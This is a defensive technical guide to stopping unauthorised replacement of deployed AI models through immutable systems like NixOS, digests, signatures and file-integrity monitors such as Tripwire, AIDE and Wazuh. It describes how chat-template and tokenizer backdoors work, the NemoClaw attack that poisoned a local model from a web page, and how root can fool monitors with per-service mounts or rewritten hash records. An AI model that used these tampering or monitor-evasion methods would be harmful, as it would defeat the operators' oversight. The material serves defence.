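# Immutable system configuration and integrity monitoring against unauthorised model replacement

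## How a deployed model can be replaced, and by whom

Immutable system configuration and integrity monitoring are two ways to make sure a computer runs the software its owners approved. An immutable system is an operating system whose core files are read-only during normal operation; administrators update it by replacing the whole system. Integrity monitoring compares the files on a machine with a recorded good state and reports differences. Administrators used both on ordinary servers long before anyone served a language model. Applied to AI, they address whether the model answering users' requests is the one the organisation tested and approved.

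Model replacement means any unapproved change to which model answers requests. Someone may swap or edit the model's files, add a small component, or leave every file alone and point the server at a different model. This is harder to detect than a tampered web page. The files can exceed 100 GB, so checking them is slow. The replacement also loads without an error and replies in fluent text, so a single reply seldom reveals the change.

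### What a served model consists of

The largest part of a deployed model is its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which are stored in one or more big files. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the US research institute RAND, lists degraded performance and targeted attacks among the consequences of altered weights. An operator can also load an adapter, a much smaller file of extra weights that the server combines with the main ones. An adapter can, in effect, retrain the model's behaviour without changing the main files.

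The tokenizer is a table that converts text into numbered pieces (tokens) and converts the model's output back into text. Training fixes which number stands for which word. In an example from the chipmaker NVIDIA, 3499 stands for "admit". If someone edits the table so that "deny" also maps to 3499, then in every later run the model receives an instruction to admit when a user types an instruction to deny entry. The table is plain text and far easier to alter than weights. NVIDIA points out that an attacker needs write access only to the online repository or to the server's local copy. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found that the attack works in three common model formats.

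An attacker can also edit the chat template, a short program that joins the messages of a conversation into the single text that the model reads. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this attack in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, without changing the model's weights. They edited fewer than ten lines. The new template behaves exactly like the original unless the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase, in which case it puts the attacker's instructions at the start of the prompt. Across eighteen models from seven families, the trigger cut accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% on average. The researchers measured no degradation without the trigger, so an operator who tried the model on ordinary questions would have seen nothing wrong. The altered files also passed every automated security scan at Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models.

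The system prompt holds the operator's standing instructions and precedes each conversation. Editing it changes the model's answers immediately, as unapproved edits to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok did in 2025. Changes to other software around the model can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traced complaints about worse answers to three changes in the coding tool Claude Code and two related products. The servers that run the model were unaffected.

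The serving program loads the weights, runs the computation and picks each next token. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes a decline in the quality of Claude's answers during August and early September 2025 to infrastructure bugs alone. One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Even with no attacker involved, Anthropic could not at first tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August.

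The last two items are short pieces of text, the service definition and the model reference. The service definition is a file that specifies which program the operating system starts, under which account and with which options. One of those options is the model reference, which is the path or name of the model files to load. Changing one line of the definition can replace the model as completely as overwriting all its weights.

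### The example server, and where a swap can happen

The following sections use the example of a single Linux server with a 140 GB model. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) gives that size for a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each. The server downloads the files from a storage bucket into a fixed directory, `/srv/model`. One system service, `model.service`, starts the serving program, which reads the directory and answers requests.

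The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system, and every program must go through it to reach the disk, the network or another program's memory. Root is the account with full administrative rights, and the kernel exempts it from the ordinary file permissions that apply to other accounts. In the example, root owns `/srv/model` and the service definition. The serving program runs under its own service account, which can read both but cannot modify them. Many real installations are less strict and let the serving program download and manage its own models.

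A deployed model can be replaced at any point between remote storage and the answer it returns. Kliukovkin examined KServe, a widely used platform for serving models on clusters of machines. In its most common set-up, a start-up program fetches the model from storage through a mutable reference, a name that stays the same even if the contents change, and does not verify what it fetched. Anyone who controls the storage can therefore replace the model.

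Criminals have already used such a reference. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them, though the scan could detect only what its author knew how to recognise. Two came from one account, which hid a Windows trojan at the end of the model files. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the account changed the chat template on 26 November, and from then on the models began every reply with a command that unpacks and runs the trojan. People who downloaded the same model under the same name a day apart got different behaviour.

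Anyone who can alter traffic on the network path can replace the bytes being downloaded. They have the same power over the example server as someone who controls the bucket, so the two count as one kind of attacker below.

The files may sit on the local disk for months, and a check made at download cannot detect later changes. The interval between verifying a file and using it is the check-to-use gap. Kliukovkin concedes that the verification design he proposed for KServe has one. The platform would verify the model once, at start-up, and other programs that share the storage volume could modify it afterwards. If only the serving program restarts, it reads the local copy again without a new check.

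An edit to the service definition can make the server load a different model from another directory, while the approved files stay in `/srv/model` and still match every record. Finally, an attacker can alter the weights in memory after the server has loaded them, without changing anything on disk.

### Five attackers

The defences that work against model replacement depend on who attempts it. The rest of the discussion refers to five kinds of attacker, and the table shows what each can reach on the example server.

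| Attacker | Who this is | What they can change | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage attacker | Someone who can change files in the bucket, registry or hub | Whatever the server downloads next | Files already on the server, the service definition, memory |
| Service-account attacker | Someone who can run code or commands with the serving program's rights, but not as root | The serving program's memory and its answers; any file that the service account may write | Root's files, including `/srv/model` and the service definition |
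| Root attacker | Someone with administrative access to the server | Every writable file, the service definition, the memory of every ordinary program, the monitoring software and its local logs | Keys and records on other machines; start-up measurements in protected hardware |
| Hardware attacker | Someone who controls the firmware or the management controller, or can touch the machine | The code that runs before the operating system, and the disks themselves | Keys and records on other machines |
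| Release approver | Someone whose sign-off makes a change legitimate | The definition of "approved" | Nothing that a technical check protects |

The management controller in the table is a small separate computer on the server's circuit board that lets administrators restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely. Cloud providers and data-centre staff often have this kind of access to machines that their customers consider their own.

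An AI agent with administrative rights counts as a root attacker. NVIDIA's set-up instructions for coding agents already have the agent continue if it can run commands as root without a password.

The person who approves releases can replace a deployed model without breaking into any system. If they approve the wrong model, whether from malice, under pressure or by mistake, every digest still matches and every signature still verifies, so only rules governing the people involved can help.

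Published guidance on securing model weights tends to focus on theft rather than replacement. RAND lists six controls for weights in deployment, mainly encryption and access limits, and links all of them to model theft. Several also make tampering harder, but encryption at rest, which hides the weights from thieves, doesn't show which model a server has loaded.

### Digest, signature and Merkle tree

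Almost every control in this field relies on a digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit digest for a file of any size. Changing one bit of the 140 GB file gives a completely different digest. An attacker trying random files would need around 2²⁵⁶ attempts to match a given digest, too many for any computer to make.

If the expected digest is stored in the same bucket as the model, a storage attacker can replace both, and the check will pass. To make such a replacement detectable, the signer uses a private key to produce a signature for one particular digest. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge it without the private key. The storage attacker can still overwrite the model file but can't produce a valid signature for the new one.

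A server that accepts any model with a valid signature will also accept last year's model, which the same organisation signed but has since withdrawn. If the server's configuration also pins a digest, the expected hash of the model, the server will accept only that version. Kliukovkin's design includes both checks because the pin detects files that changed or references that moved, while the signature establishes who endorsed the bytes.

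Computing a digest of 140 GB means reading 140 GB, which is impractical before every small read. A Merkle tree avoids it. Split the file into blocks of 4,096 bytes, about 34 million of them, and compute a digest of each. Then join the digests in pairs, compute a digest of each pair, and repeat until one value is left. That top value commits to every block, because a change anywhere alters each digest on the way up. To check a single block, the computer needs that block and the 26 or so neighbouring digests on its path to the top, a few hundred bytes more, and can ignore the rest of the file. (Engineers often call the top value the root hash. It has nothing to do with the root account.)

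### Prevention, detection and proof

Controls against model replacement serve one or more of three purposes, and confusing these purposes leads people to trust a control for something it doesn't do.

Prevention makes the swap fail. If the example server refuses to start when the digest of `/srv/model` differs from the pinned value, a storage attacker who changed the bucket can cause at most an outage. Detection alerts someone after the swap. A monitor that compares the files once an hour can be up to an hour late, and users get answers from the wrong model in the meantime. Detection also fails if the attacker can block the alert, which an attacker with root access to the monitor's machine can usually do.

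Proof to an outsider means evidence that convinces someone who has no reason to trust the operator, such as a customer or a regulator. The operator's own logs are not enough, because anyone with root access can rewrite them. The evidence has to come from something the operator's administrators don't control, which in practice means a key inside the hardware. An organisation needs this kind of proof if it has promised the public that it serves a particular tested model, but not if it is worried only about outside intruders.

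### The NemoClaw case

On 25 August 2026, Itach and Luz of Oasis Security published *Drive-By Agent Hijacking*, which describes an attack that altered a deployed model's behaviour from a web page. The attack targeted NemoClaw, NVIDIA's free software for running AI agents inside a sandbox that limits which files and networks they can access. NemoClaw can supply an agent with a model through Ollama, a popular program for serving models on one's own computer. According to the paper, the weak point was the connection between the sandbox and Ollama.

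Ollama has no login. By default, it accepts connections only from the same computer and checks whether browser requests name a local address. The sandbox could not connect under that default, so NemoClaw set Ollama to listen on every network connection, a mode in which Ollama skips the address check. The researchers then used DNS rebinding, an old technique in which a website's name first points to the attacker's server and later to the visitor's own machine, while the browser keeps treating both as the same site. The web page could then send Ollama any command that its owner could.

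The researchers rewrote the chat template so that it appended their text to every system prompt it received. They had first considered adding a hidden system prompt, but the agent sends its own, which would have overridden theirs. In the demonstration, they asked the agent a question, opened the web page and asked the same question again. The second answer contained their marker. The change persisted in new conversations, and the model's name, size and metadata looked the same as before.

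The attacker needed no account, password or other privilege on the victim's machine. The attack worked if the victim visited one web page, or if the attacker was on the same local network. It gave the attacker control of the serving program and the model definitions that program could write, which is roughly what an attacker with the service account would have. It did not involve root access. On the example server, the service account can't write to `/srv/model`, so a permanent edit of this kind would have failed, though an intruder could still have interfered with the running program.

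NVIDIA confirmed part of this in the public vulnerability record it filed, reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65105* (2026). The company describes missing authentication in NemoClaw for Linux that an attacker can exploit without privileges, and rates its severity 8.1 out of 10. It lists information disclosure and denial of service as possible harms but rates the effect on integrity as "none". That rating is hard to reconcile with a demonstration that ended in an altered model, and NVIDIA does not explain it in the record. The company may have scored only what it had confirmed on Linux, whereas the researchers ran the full chain on macOS with Firefox, according to The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026). The researchers work for a company that sells security products. Nobody had reported a real attack by the day of publication.

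The accounts also differ on which versions are safe. stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) lists versions up to 0.0.25 as affected, whereas Luz told The Hacker News that version 0.0.35 brought the fix for macOS and Linux and that Windows had none. The later number is the safer one for operators to use. NVIDIA's *Use a Local Inference Server*, the documentation for 0.0.35, describes Ollama as again listening only locally on macOS and ordinary Linux, behind a gateway that requires a secret token, while Ollama on Windows remains open to the network. By September, NVIDIA's *Choose an Inference Provider* allowed Ollama on Windows only if it listened locally and rejected unfamiliar addresses.

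Two years earlier, Doussot (2024), in *Technical Advisory*, had reported this kind of attack, DNS rebinding, against Ollama. Ollama's developers added the address test in response, but NemoClaw's configuration disabled it.

These fixes all prevent attacks by one route, but they don't detect a change that has already been made. An operator with access to the server can inspect a model's template, because Ollama returns it to anyone who requests it; the researchers relied on this themselves. Luz told SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026) that the change sits "one layer beneath anything a guardrail or an operator can see". That is true of someone who watches conversations, but too strong for an operator with server access. An operator who had recorded the approved template could have compared it with the one on the server and found the extra text. A digest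 of the weights alone would have been the same before and after the attack.

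## Declarative configuration and read-only system images

Comparing a server with its approved state requires a complete record of that state, which few ordinary Linux machines have. Over the years, administrators install packages and edit files under `/etc`, and the actual settings diverge from their documentation, a problem known as configuration drift. On a machine that has drifted, an unapproved edit to `model.service` is hard to distinguish from a legitimate but undocumented fix.

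With declarative configuration, administrators describe the whole system in text, and a tool builds the software and settings from that description. The best-known Linux distribution of this kind is NixOS, which grew out of the package manager Nix. *NixOS* (2025), from the security company Snyk's research group, Snyk Labs, highlights that one file can configure the entire system.

### From a text to a running system

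The administrator writes the configuration in the Nix language, listing packages, accounts, services and their options. On a rebuild, Nix evaluates this configuration and writes a build recipe, called a derivation, for each component. The recipe specifies the source, the build program, its arguments and every other component the build uses.

Nix then carries out each recipe or downloads the result from a binary cache, a server of prebuilt packages. A background program, the Nix daemon, manages this work. It runs as root, but the builds run under restricted accounts, according to a security advisory from Lix (2025), which maintains its own version of Nix.

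Every result goes into the directory `/nix/store` under its own name. The official documentation site, nix.dev, gives the example `q06x3jll2yfzckz2bzqak089p43ixkkq-firefox-33.1`, a 20-byte digest written as 32 characters, followed by a readable label. Two versions of a program have different digests, so an update doesn't overwrite the old version.

Components refer to each other by these full paths. The serving program contains the path of the exact mathematics library it loads, and that library contains the paths of its own dependencies. A component's closure is the complete set of things it needs, found by following every reference from it. The whole system has a single store path, whose closure includes the kernel, all the programs and all the service definitions. If someone changes one option of `model.service` in the configuration text, the definition gets a new path, and so does the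 system that refers to it. This structure resembles a Merkle tree, except that most of the digests are computed from build recipes rather than from the bytes of the built files.

To put the new system into use, NixOS records its path as a numbered generation and moves a symbolic link, a small file that points to another path, from the old system to the new one. Linux replaces a link in a single step, so after a power cut the link points to one complete system or the other. NixOS then restarts the affected services, which takes longer and can fail halfway. Old generations stay in the boot menu until someone deletes them, and NixOS rolls back by moving the link again. Anyone with root can use a rollback to restore a model that the organisation has withdrawn, so operators should delete generations they no longer consider safe.

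### Paths that fix a recipe and paths that fix the bytes

For most packages, Nix computes the digest in the path from the build recipe. Zakaria (2025), in *What's in a Nix store path*, calls these hashes input-derived, or "pessimistic". A changed comment in a build script produces a new path even if the finished program is identical. More importantly, the path does not determine the output, so if an intruder controls the build machine, the altered program gets the same path as the genuine one would have had.

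According to nix.dev's *Content-Addressing Store Objects*, the digest in a content-addressed path comes only from the files, their references to other store paths, the location of the store and the name. Anyone who has the files can recompute it. Snyk Labs calls the store's files content-addressed in general, which is looser than the documentation's use of the term and would lead a reader to expect the same of an ordinary package path.

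Downloads get the stronger kind of path. Each is a fixed-output derivation, which means its recipe declares the expected hash in advance. Nix lets these builds use the network, which it denies to ordinary builds. nix.dev calls this exception "carefully controlled impurity", since the hash fixes the output however the build produces it. According to nix.dev's *Advanced Attributes*, Nix hashes the result after the download and compares it with the declared value.

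nix.dev's *Complete Store Path Calculation* gives the arithmetic. For a single downloaded file, Nix puts the declared digest into a short text that begins with `fixed:out:` and computes the SHA-256 of that text. It joins the result with the store's location and the file's name, hashes again and shortens the outcome to 20 bytes. For an ordinary package, the recipe takes the place of the short text. Before hashing a recipe, Nix replaces any download it depends on with that download's declared hash, so moving a source file to a different web server doesn't rename every package built from it.

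### The 140 GB model as a declared file

On the example server, the relevant part of the configuration could look like this:

```nix
let
  weights = pkgs.fetchurl {
    url  = bucketAddress;
    hash = approvedDigest;
  };
in {
  systemd.services.model = {
    wantedBy = [ "multi-user.target" ];
    serviceConfig = {
      User = "model";
      ExecStart = "${server}/bin/serve --model ${weights}";
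    };
  };
}
```

The function `fetchurl` creates a fixed-output recipe, and `server` stands for the package of the serving program. Nix replaces each `${weights}` with the full store path of the weights. The service definition therefore contains a path derived from the hash of the approved bytes, whereas the original server used the fixed directory `/srv/model`. The tokenizer and chat template need hashes too. An operator can declare each file separately or use one hash for the whole model directory, and that hash would also change if someone edited the template.

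Suppose a storage attacker now overwrites the file in the bucket. A server that already has the approved weights is unaffected, because Nix does not contact the bucket when the path exists. A new server downloads 140 GB, gets the wrong hash and stops the rebuild with an error.

This reuse of existing paths can also hide an engineer's mistake. If someone changes the address to that of a new model with the same file name but forgets to change the hash, Nix finds the old path in the store and keeps using it without a warning. The server keeps the old, approved model while the engineer thinks they have installed the new one.

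An attacker using the service account can't write to the weights, because root owns the files, nobody has write permission, and NixOS also mounts the store read-only. Snyk Labs showed that even root gets an error when it tries to create a file there in the normal way. The service account may be able to add a new file through the daemon, since the default settings allow everyone to, but the new file gets a new path and `model.service` still contains the old path.

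An administrator who wants to change a setting by hand meets the same obstacle, because the service definition is also in the store. They can instead put an override in a writable directory such as `/run`. The program that starts and supervises services, systemd, combines overrides with the original definition. An override in `/run` lasts until the next reboot, and a NixOS rebuild doesn't remove it. Drift is therefore still possible, but in fewer places. It remains unrestricted in `/var`, in users' home directories and in any file under `/etc` that the configuration doesn't manage.

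The approved way to change a setting is to edit the configuration text and rebuild. Two machines that evaluate the same text with the same package versions get the same path for the whole system before building anything. An operator can evaluate the approved text on a separate machine and compare the result with the path the server is using. A mismatch reveals an unapproved generation, but the comparison won't detect an override in `/run`. Anyone who can change the approved text can also change the model, so reviewing the configuration repository is part of the defence.

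### Costs of keeping weights in the store

The store protects files against changes but does not keep them secret. Every account on the machine can read them, as the permissions in Snyk Labs' listings show. If an organisation puts proprietary weights there, anyone who compromises, for example, the logging program can copy them. The store also contains recipes, so a download password written into one is just as exposed.

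To keep the weights secret, operators can run nothing else on the server or use systemd to hide the path from other services. They can also keep the weights in a private directory outside the store and put only the expected digest in the configuration. The weights then lose the store's protection against writing, so the server needs to check them against the digest before loading them.

Disk space is also a problem. Each version of the example model takes 140 GB, so keeping one older version for rollback brings the total to 280 GB. *Rootless Nix Daemon*, by Obsidian Systems, a software consultancy that works on Nix, points out that the store grows without limit unless someone runs the garbage collector, which deletes paths nothing refers to. Since a security fix in 2024, Nix has also copied each download before registering it in the store, so installing one model may briefly need room for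 two. According to Christensen (2026), in *Changelog*, Determinate Nix, a commercial version of Nix, now copies files by sharing disk blocks where the file system allows it. This should reduce the space needed.

### Reproducible builds

A package path that commits only to a recipe does not show that the package's bytes came from that recipe. Binary caches sign their packages, so a server can verify that the bytes came from a cache it trusts, but the signature does not protect against an intruder who controlled the cache's build machine. Independent parties can check for such tampering by building the package themselves and comparing digests, provided the build is reproducible. A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source, tools and instructions gets bit-for-bit identical output.

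In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) measured how many packages build reproducibly in nixpkgs, the collection from which NixOS takes its software. In April 2023, when nixpkgs held over 70,000 packages, more than 90.5% were reproducible and about 9.4% were not. They use the first figure to argue against the belief that reproducible builds work only for small, carefully chosen sets of software, and the second to argue against the belief that Nix guarantees them.

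If failures occurred at random, the chance that all of 100 packages on a server were reproducible at this rate would be about 1 in 20,000. They probably don't, since the most widely used packages get the most attention, but an operator can still expect a few components that nobody can confirm by rebuilding. NVIDIA supplies the libraries that run a model on its chips largely as finished binaries, so repeating the Nix build confirms only that Nix packaged the same download.

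Retraining a large model to check its weights would be enormously expensive and would rarely give identical numbers, so checks on the weights rely entirely on the declared digest. Reproducible system images are also useful in remote attestation, where they let an outsider calculate the expected reference values independently.

### Systems that ship as one image

NixOS assembles a machine from thousands of separate paths, while other distributions deliver the operating system as one finished image and replace it whole. OSTree, the basis of Fedora CoreOS, stores system files under their digests and assembles a directory tree from them. The newer tool bootc delivers such a tree as a container image, the format developers already use to package server applications. Talos, Bottlerocket and Flatcar are small systems for machines that mainly run containers.

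| System | Read-only in normal running | Writable | Update | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSTree and bootc | `/usr`; in stricter set-ups everything except the writable areas | `/etc` and `/var` | Prepares the new tree beside the old one and switches at a reboot | Boots the previous tree, with that tree's copy of `/etc` |
| Talos | The whole root file system | `/var`; the machine's settings, through a network interface | Installs a second image and reboots | Returns to the previous image, automatically if the new one fails to start |
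| Bottlerocket | The root file system, which the kernel checks with dm-verity | A data partition; stored settings, from which the system recreates `/etc` in memory at every boot | Writes to a second set of partitions and reboots | Switches back to the first set |
| Flatcar | `/usr`, which the kernel checks with dm-verity | The rest, including `/etc` and `/var` | Writes to a second `/usr` partition and reboots | Switches back to the first partition |

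These differences affect how long an unapproved change survives. OSTree carries local changes in `/etc` forward when it updates the system, so an override that points `model.service` at other weights can survive any number of updates. Flatcar also keeps `/etc` on a writable disk. Bottlerocket discards hand edits to `/etc` at each boot but keeps changes made through its settings interface. Talos has no shell or remote login, which removes the usual ways to edit a machine by hand, but someone with an administrator's certificate can still change its settings or install a new image.

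None of these systems protects the model by default. Flatcar's and Bottlerocket's system partitions are far too small for 140 GB of weights. A bootc image could contain them, but most operators keep the weights separate from the operating system so that they can update either one alone. The weights then end up in `/var` or on a data disk, which stay writable, so an operating system described as immutable gives some assurance about the serving program but little about the model.

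Operators of container clusters can narrow this gap by packaging the model as a separate container image. Kubernetes, the most common software for managing such clusters, can mount the image read-only, and the operator can refer to it by digest instead of by a name such as "latest". The machine checks the digest when it downloads the image but doesn't normally check the unpacked copy again, so root can alter that copy later.

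### Models that the configuration only names

A system with a declarative configuration can still fetch a model that the configuration does not pin. If `model.service` starts the serving program with the name of a model on a public hub, the program downloads whatever the name refers to at that moment and stores it in a writable directory. The weights can therefore be wrong even when every store path on the machine is correct.

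This can easily happen on NixOS with Ollama, the serving program in the NemoClaw case. Administrators use the NixOS option `loadModels` to list, by name, the models the server should have. NixOS then starts Ollama and has it pull each model from Ollama's registry into Ollama's own data directory, where the service account can write. The configuration contains no hash of the weights or the template. An attacker who altered the template through Ollama's interface, as Itach and Luz did, would leave the NixOS generation unchanged.

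The same is true of the KServe set-up that Kliukovkin examined. Keeping a declarative file under version control reliably records any mutable reference in it, but not the bytes that the reference points to. The declaration also has to include a digest, and some component has to check the download against that digest.

### What root can change

A read-only mount is a kernel setting that root can change. Obsidian Systems explains that the Nix daemon, when it starts, creates its own private view of the file system and remounts the store there as writable. The developers made the store read-only for everything else to stop faulty programs running as root from corrupting it by accident. An attacker with root can also remount the store as writable and then overwrite the weights under their old name.

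An attacker with root access can also leave the weights unchanged and mount another file over their path. Any program that opens the path then reads the attacker's file, while the approved bytes remain on the disk. Linux can limit such a mount to a single service, so that the serving program reads the replacement while a monitoring program that opens the same path reads the approved file and detects no change.

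An attacker can redirect the service by placing an override in `/run` that gives `model.service` a start command with a path outside the store. The system link still points to the approved generation, and every file in it is intact, but systemd no longer runs only the service definition in the store.

Nix has a command that checks the store by comparing the files in each path with a hash that Nix recorded in a local database when the files arrived. Root can also write to the database, so an attacker with root access who alters a file can change the recorded hash to match.

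Checks from outside the server work better, but the information they need depends on the kind of path. The approved configuration text contains the digest of the weights, so someone who has a copy of that text elsewhere, and can read the server's disk without relying on its software, can detect altered weights whatever the database contains. For an ordinary package, the path isn't enough, and the checker also needs the signed record from the binary cache. In image-based systems, dm-verity makes the kernel reject altered blocks, so an attacker can't rewrite system files in place but can still redirect the service.

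### Flaws that turned ordinary accounts into root

On NixOS, keeping the service-account attacker out of the store depends on the daemon, which accepts requests from ordinary accounts and carries them out with root privileges. Obsidian Systems puts the daemon's size at more than 100,000 lines of C++. By default, every account may use it. In the forum discussion of a 2025 *Security Advisory*, one participant noted that this potentially includes service accounts, unless the administrator has hardened their services. An attacker who took over the serving program could then use a flaw in the daemon to become root and replace the model by any of the methods above.

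Snyk Labs published such a route in July 2025. When a build failed, Nix moved its output into the store to help with debugging. A program outside the build's sandbox could keep an open connection to that directory and write to it after the build ended. The researchers then found that the garbage collector, which runs with root privileges, relied on the store's contents not changing. It checked a directory and then reopened it by its full path, so a user who swapped a parent directory in between could redirect it. The researchers used this check-to-use gap to gain root from any ordinary account on a standard NixOS installation. NixOS's *Security Advisory* on the flaws confirms that an attacker could combine them to gain root, and lists every system that builds untrusted recipes as affected.

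The next serious flaw came from the fix for an earlier one. In 2024 the developers fixed CVE-2024-27297, which let a download alter its output after Nix had checked the hash, undermining the guarantee on which a declared model depends. The fix made Nix copy the output to a fresh location before registering it. However, the copying code followed symbolic links planted by the build, so a user could make the daemon write a file of their choice anywhere on the system. NixOS's *Nix security advisory* of April 2026 warns that anyone allowed to submit builds could become root this way, and that all default NixOS configurations were vulnerable. OSV's public database entry, *CVE-2026-39860* (2026), rates the severity 9.0 out of 10. Lix was not affected because it had fixed the 2024 flaw differently. While the new flaw was still secret, the NixOS team switched its own build machines to Lix.

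In May 2026, Nix and Lix both disclosed memory errors in the code that reads Nix's archive format. *An exploitable integer overflow in Lix* (Lix, 2026) explains the error in Lix. Each item in an archive begins with its length, and Lix reserves 8 bytes more than that length. A malicious archive gives the length as 2⁶⁴ − 8. Adding 8 makes 2⁶⁴, one more than the largest number that fits in the 64-bit variable, so the sum wraps round to 0. Lix then reserves no space and writes the attacker's data over whatever lies next in memory.

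Nix had a different error, in which unlimited nesting inside an archive made the archive reader overrun its working memory. OSV's *CVE-2026-44028* (2026) nonetheless attributes this error to both Nix and Lix. The Lix project blames a mix-up at MITRE, which manages CVE numbering.

These errors were harder to exploit than the one in April. According to NixOS's *Security Advisory* of May 2026, an attacker needed permission to use the daemon and a way to weaken address randomisation, which places programs at unpredictable positions in memory. Lix estimates that an attack on a default build would take about an hour and millions of attempts, leaving traces in the daemon's logs for anyone who monitors them. An attack on a Lix build without address randomisation would succeed immediately. *Local privilege escalation in Lix and Nix* (Gerbet, 2026) lists the repaired versions, the newest of which are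 Nix 2.34.7 and Lix 2.95.2.

Christensen's changelog of 20 October 2026 reports four further flaws in Determinate Nix, including another that let local users gain rights through the daemon. The next *Changelog*, published eight days later, reports a flaw relevant to a storage attacker (Christensen, 2026). Nix uses the Brotli library to decompress data from binary caches and web servers, and crafted data could crash the process and perhaps run the attacker's code. A declared hash may not protect against this, because Nix has to decompress a package before it can compare the contents with the hash.

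### Running the daemon without root, or not at all

While patches fix individual errors, Obsidian Systems worked on limiting what any error in the daemon can do, with funding from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. Its developers put the daemon in a user namespace, a Linux feature that makes a program appear to be root inside the namespace but gives it only ordinary rights outside. The one task that still needed real root was finding out which store files other users' programs have open, so that the garbage collector doesn't delete them. The developers moved this task to a much smaller helper that accepts no data from users. nix.dev's *Release 2.34.0* (2026) lists the components among the new features of February 2026, and NixOS 26.05 includes the set-up as an option.

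With this option, the daemon can no longer tell users apart, and it still relies on features that Nix labels experimental. NixOS also can't mount the store read-only, since making it writable for the daemon would require root.

Whether an attacker can replace the example model depends largely on who installed it. If root built the system image with the weights inside, root owns them, and an attacker who hijacks the unprivileged daemon can't modify them. If the daemon downloaded the weights itself, its own account owns them, and the attacker could rewrite them without becoming root.

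Lix goes further and states that its daemon is "NOT a security boundary". It advises operators of deployed servers to run without the daemon where they can. A separate machine then builds the system, and the server receives only the finished paths or a full disk image, a mode that NixOS also supports. Operators who keep the daemon can restrict access to the accounts that need it, which excludes a serving program that only reads a model. They should also add as few accounts as possible to the `trusted-users` setting, since nix.dev warns that adding an account there essentially gives it root.

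Removing the daemon from the example server would have closed the routes that Snyk Labs and the 2026 advisories describe. Removing it also makes the build machine a more valuable target, because an intruder there could put a different digest in the next system and send it to every server at once.

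## File-integrity monitoring

A read-only operating system usually leaves the 140 GB of weights on a writable disk, and an attacker with root can undo the read-only protection. An operator therefore also needs a way to detect changed files. File-integrity monitoring does this by comparing the files with a recorded good state, called the baseline.

Most current tools follow the design of Tripwire, which Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford of Purdue University released in November 1992. Intruders were breaking into machines across the Internet at the time, and administrators had trouble finding all the backdoors left behind.

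### How Tripwire works

Kim and Spafford (1993), in *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire*, describe a procedure that an administrator could follow on the example server today:

1. The administrator lists the files and directories to watch and gives each a selection mask, a short code for the attributes that matter.
2. On a freshly installed machine with no network connection, Tripwire records those attributes and one or more digests for every listed file. The administrator moves this baseline to read-only media, together with the program and its settings.
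3. At each later check, Tripwire reads the files again and builds a new record.
4. It compares the new record with the baseline and finds files that someone has added, deleted or changed. A file counts as changed only if an attribute in its mask differs.
5. It prints the expected and observed values but doesn't alter or repair anything.
6. The administrator investigates each difference, or accepts it and updates the baseline.

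For example, the mask `+pinugsm12-a` makes Tripwire compare a file's permissions, inode number (the file system's internal number for the file), number of links, owner, group, size, modification time and two digests. The mask also excludes the time of last access, which would suit the weights, since that time can change whenever the server loads them.

The masks keep reports short, because long lists of harmless changes can hide an important one. Kim and Spafford also warn against automating too much of the last step, accepting the reported changes. For example, an approved model release changes most of the files in `/srv/model` at once. An operator who accepts the whole report with a single command also accepts anything an attacker altered that day. Comparing each new digest with the release record before accepting it avoids this.

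Earlier checkers relied on short checksums designed to catch accidental errors. Kim and Spafford estimated that a workstation of the time could find a match for a login program's 16-bit checksum in 0.42 seconds, and for a 32-bit one in four hours. Tripwire therefore recorded two 128-bit digests by default, one of them MD5. Researchers have since learned to build two different files with the same MD5 digest, so a dishonest supplier could get one model approved and deliver another. AIDE, a free tool with the same design, has changed its default from MD5 to SHA3-256, according to Debian's AIDE *NEWS* file.

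### AIDE and Wazuh

AIDE stands for Advanced Intrusion Detection Environment. The command `aide --init` builds the baseline, `aide --check` compares the files with it, and `aide --update` does the same comparison and writes a new baseline for the administrator to review. Two lines of configuration would cover part of the example server:

```
/srv/model R
/etc/systemd/system R
```

According to AIDE's configuration manual, the letter `R` selects permissions, owner, size, dates, inode number, a SHA3-256 digest and several other attributes.

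AIDE is a command that checks files only when it is run. *Intrusion detection environment*, the notes that come with the AIDE package for the Linux distribution AlmaLinux, warns that the default set-up doesn't schedule any checks. An administrator who installs the package and builds a baseline has no monitoring until they add a schedule.

Exclusions are another common source of gaps. *The AIDE manual* (Lehti, Haber and colleagues) explains that AIDE treats an excluded path as a pattern that matches the beginning of a path. If the operator excludes `/srv/model/cache` because its contents change constantly, AIDE also ignores a new directory at `/srv/model/cache_adapters`.

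Wazuh is a free security platform with an agent on each monitored machine and a central manager. File monitoring is on by default. Wazuh's *syscheck*, the reference page for version 5.0, gives these defaults:

- a scan every 43,200 seconds, or 12 hours
- MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 digests
- the directories `/etc`, `/usr/bin`, `/usr/sbin`, `/bin` and `/sbin`
- no real-time monitoring
- no scanning of network drives
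- a limit of 100,000 files, beyond which the agent ignores additions

With these settings, Wazuh doesn't monitor `/srv/model`, and adding the directory may not be enough. Many operators keep each model version in its own directory and make `/srv/model` a symbolic link to the current one. If the configuration lists a link, Wazuh by default monitors the link and not the files behind it, so it would detect a redirected link but miss an edit to the weights. Wazuh also skips weights on a shared network drive unless the operator changes a separate setting.

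Some monitors also don't compute digests for files above a certain size. Before relying on a monitor, an operator should alter a few bytes in the middle of a test file as large as the weights and check whether an alert arrives.

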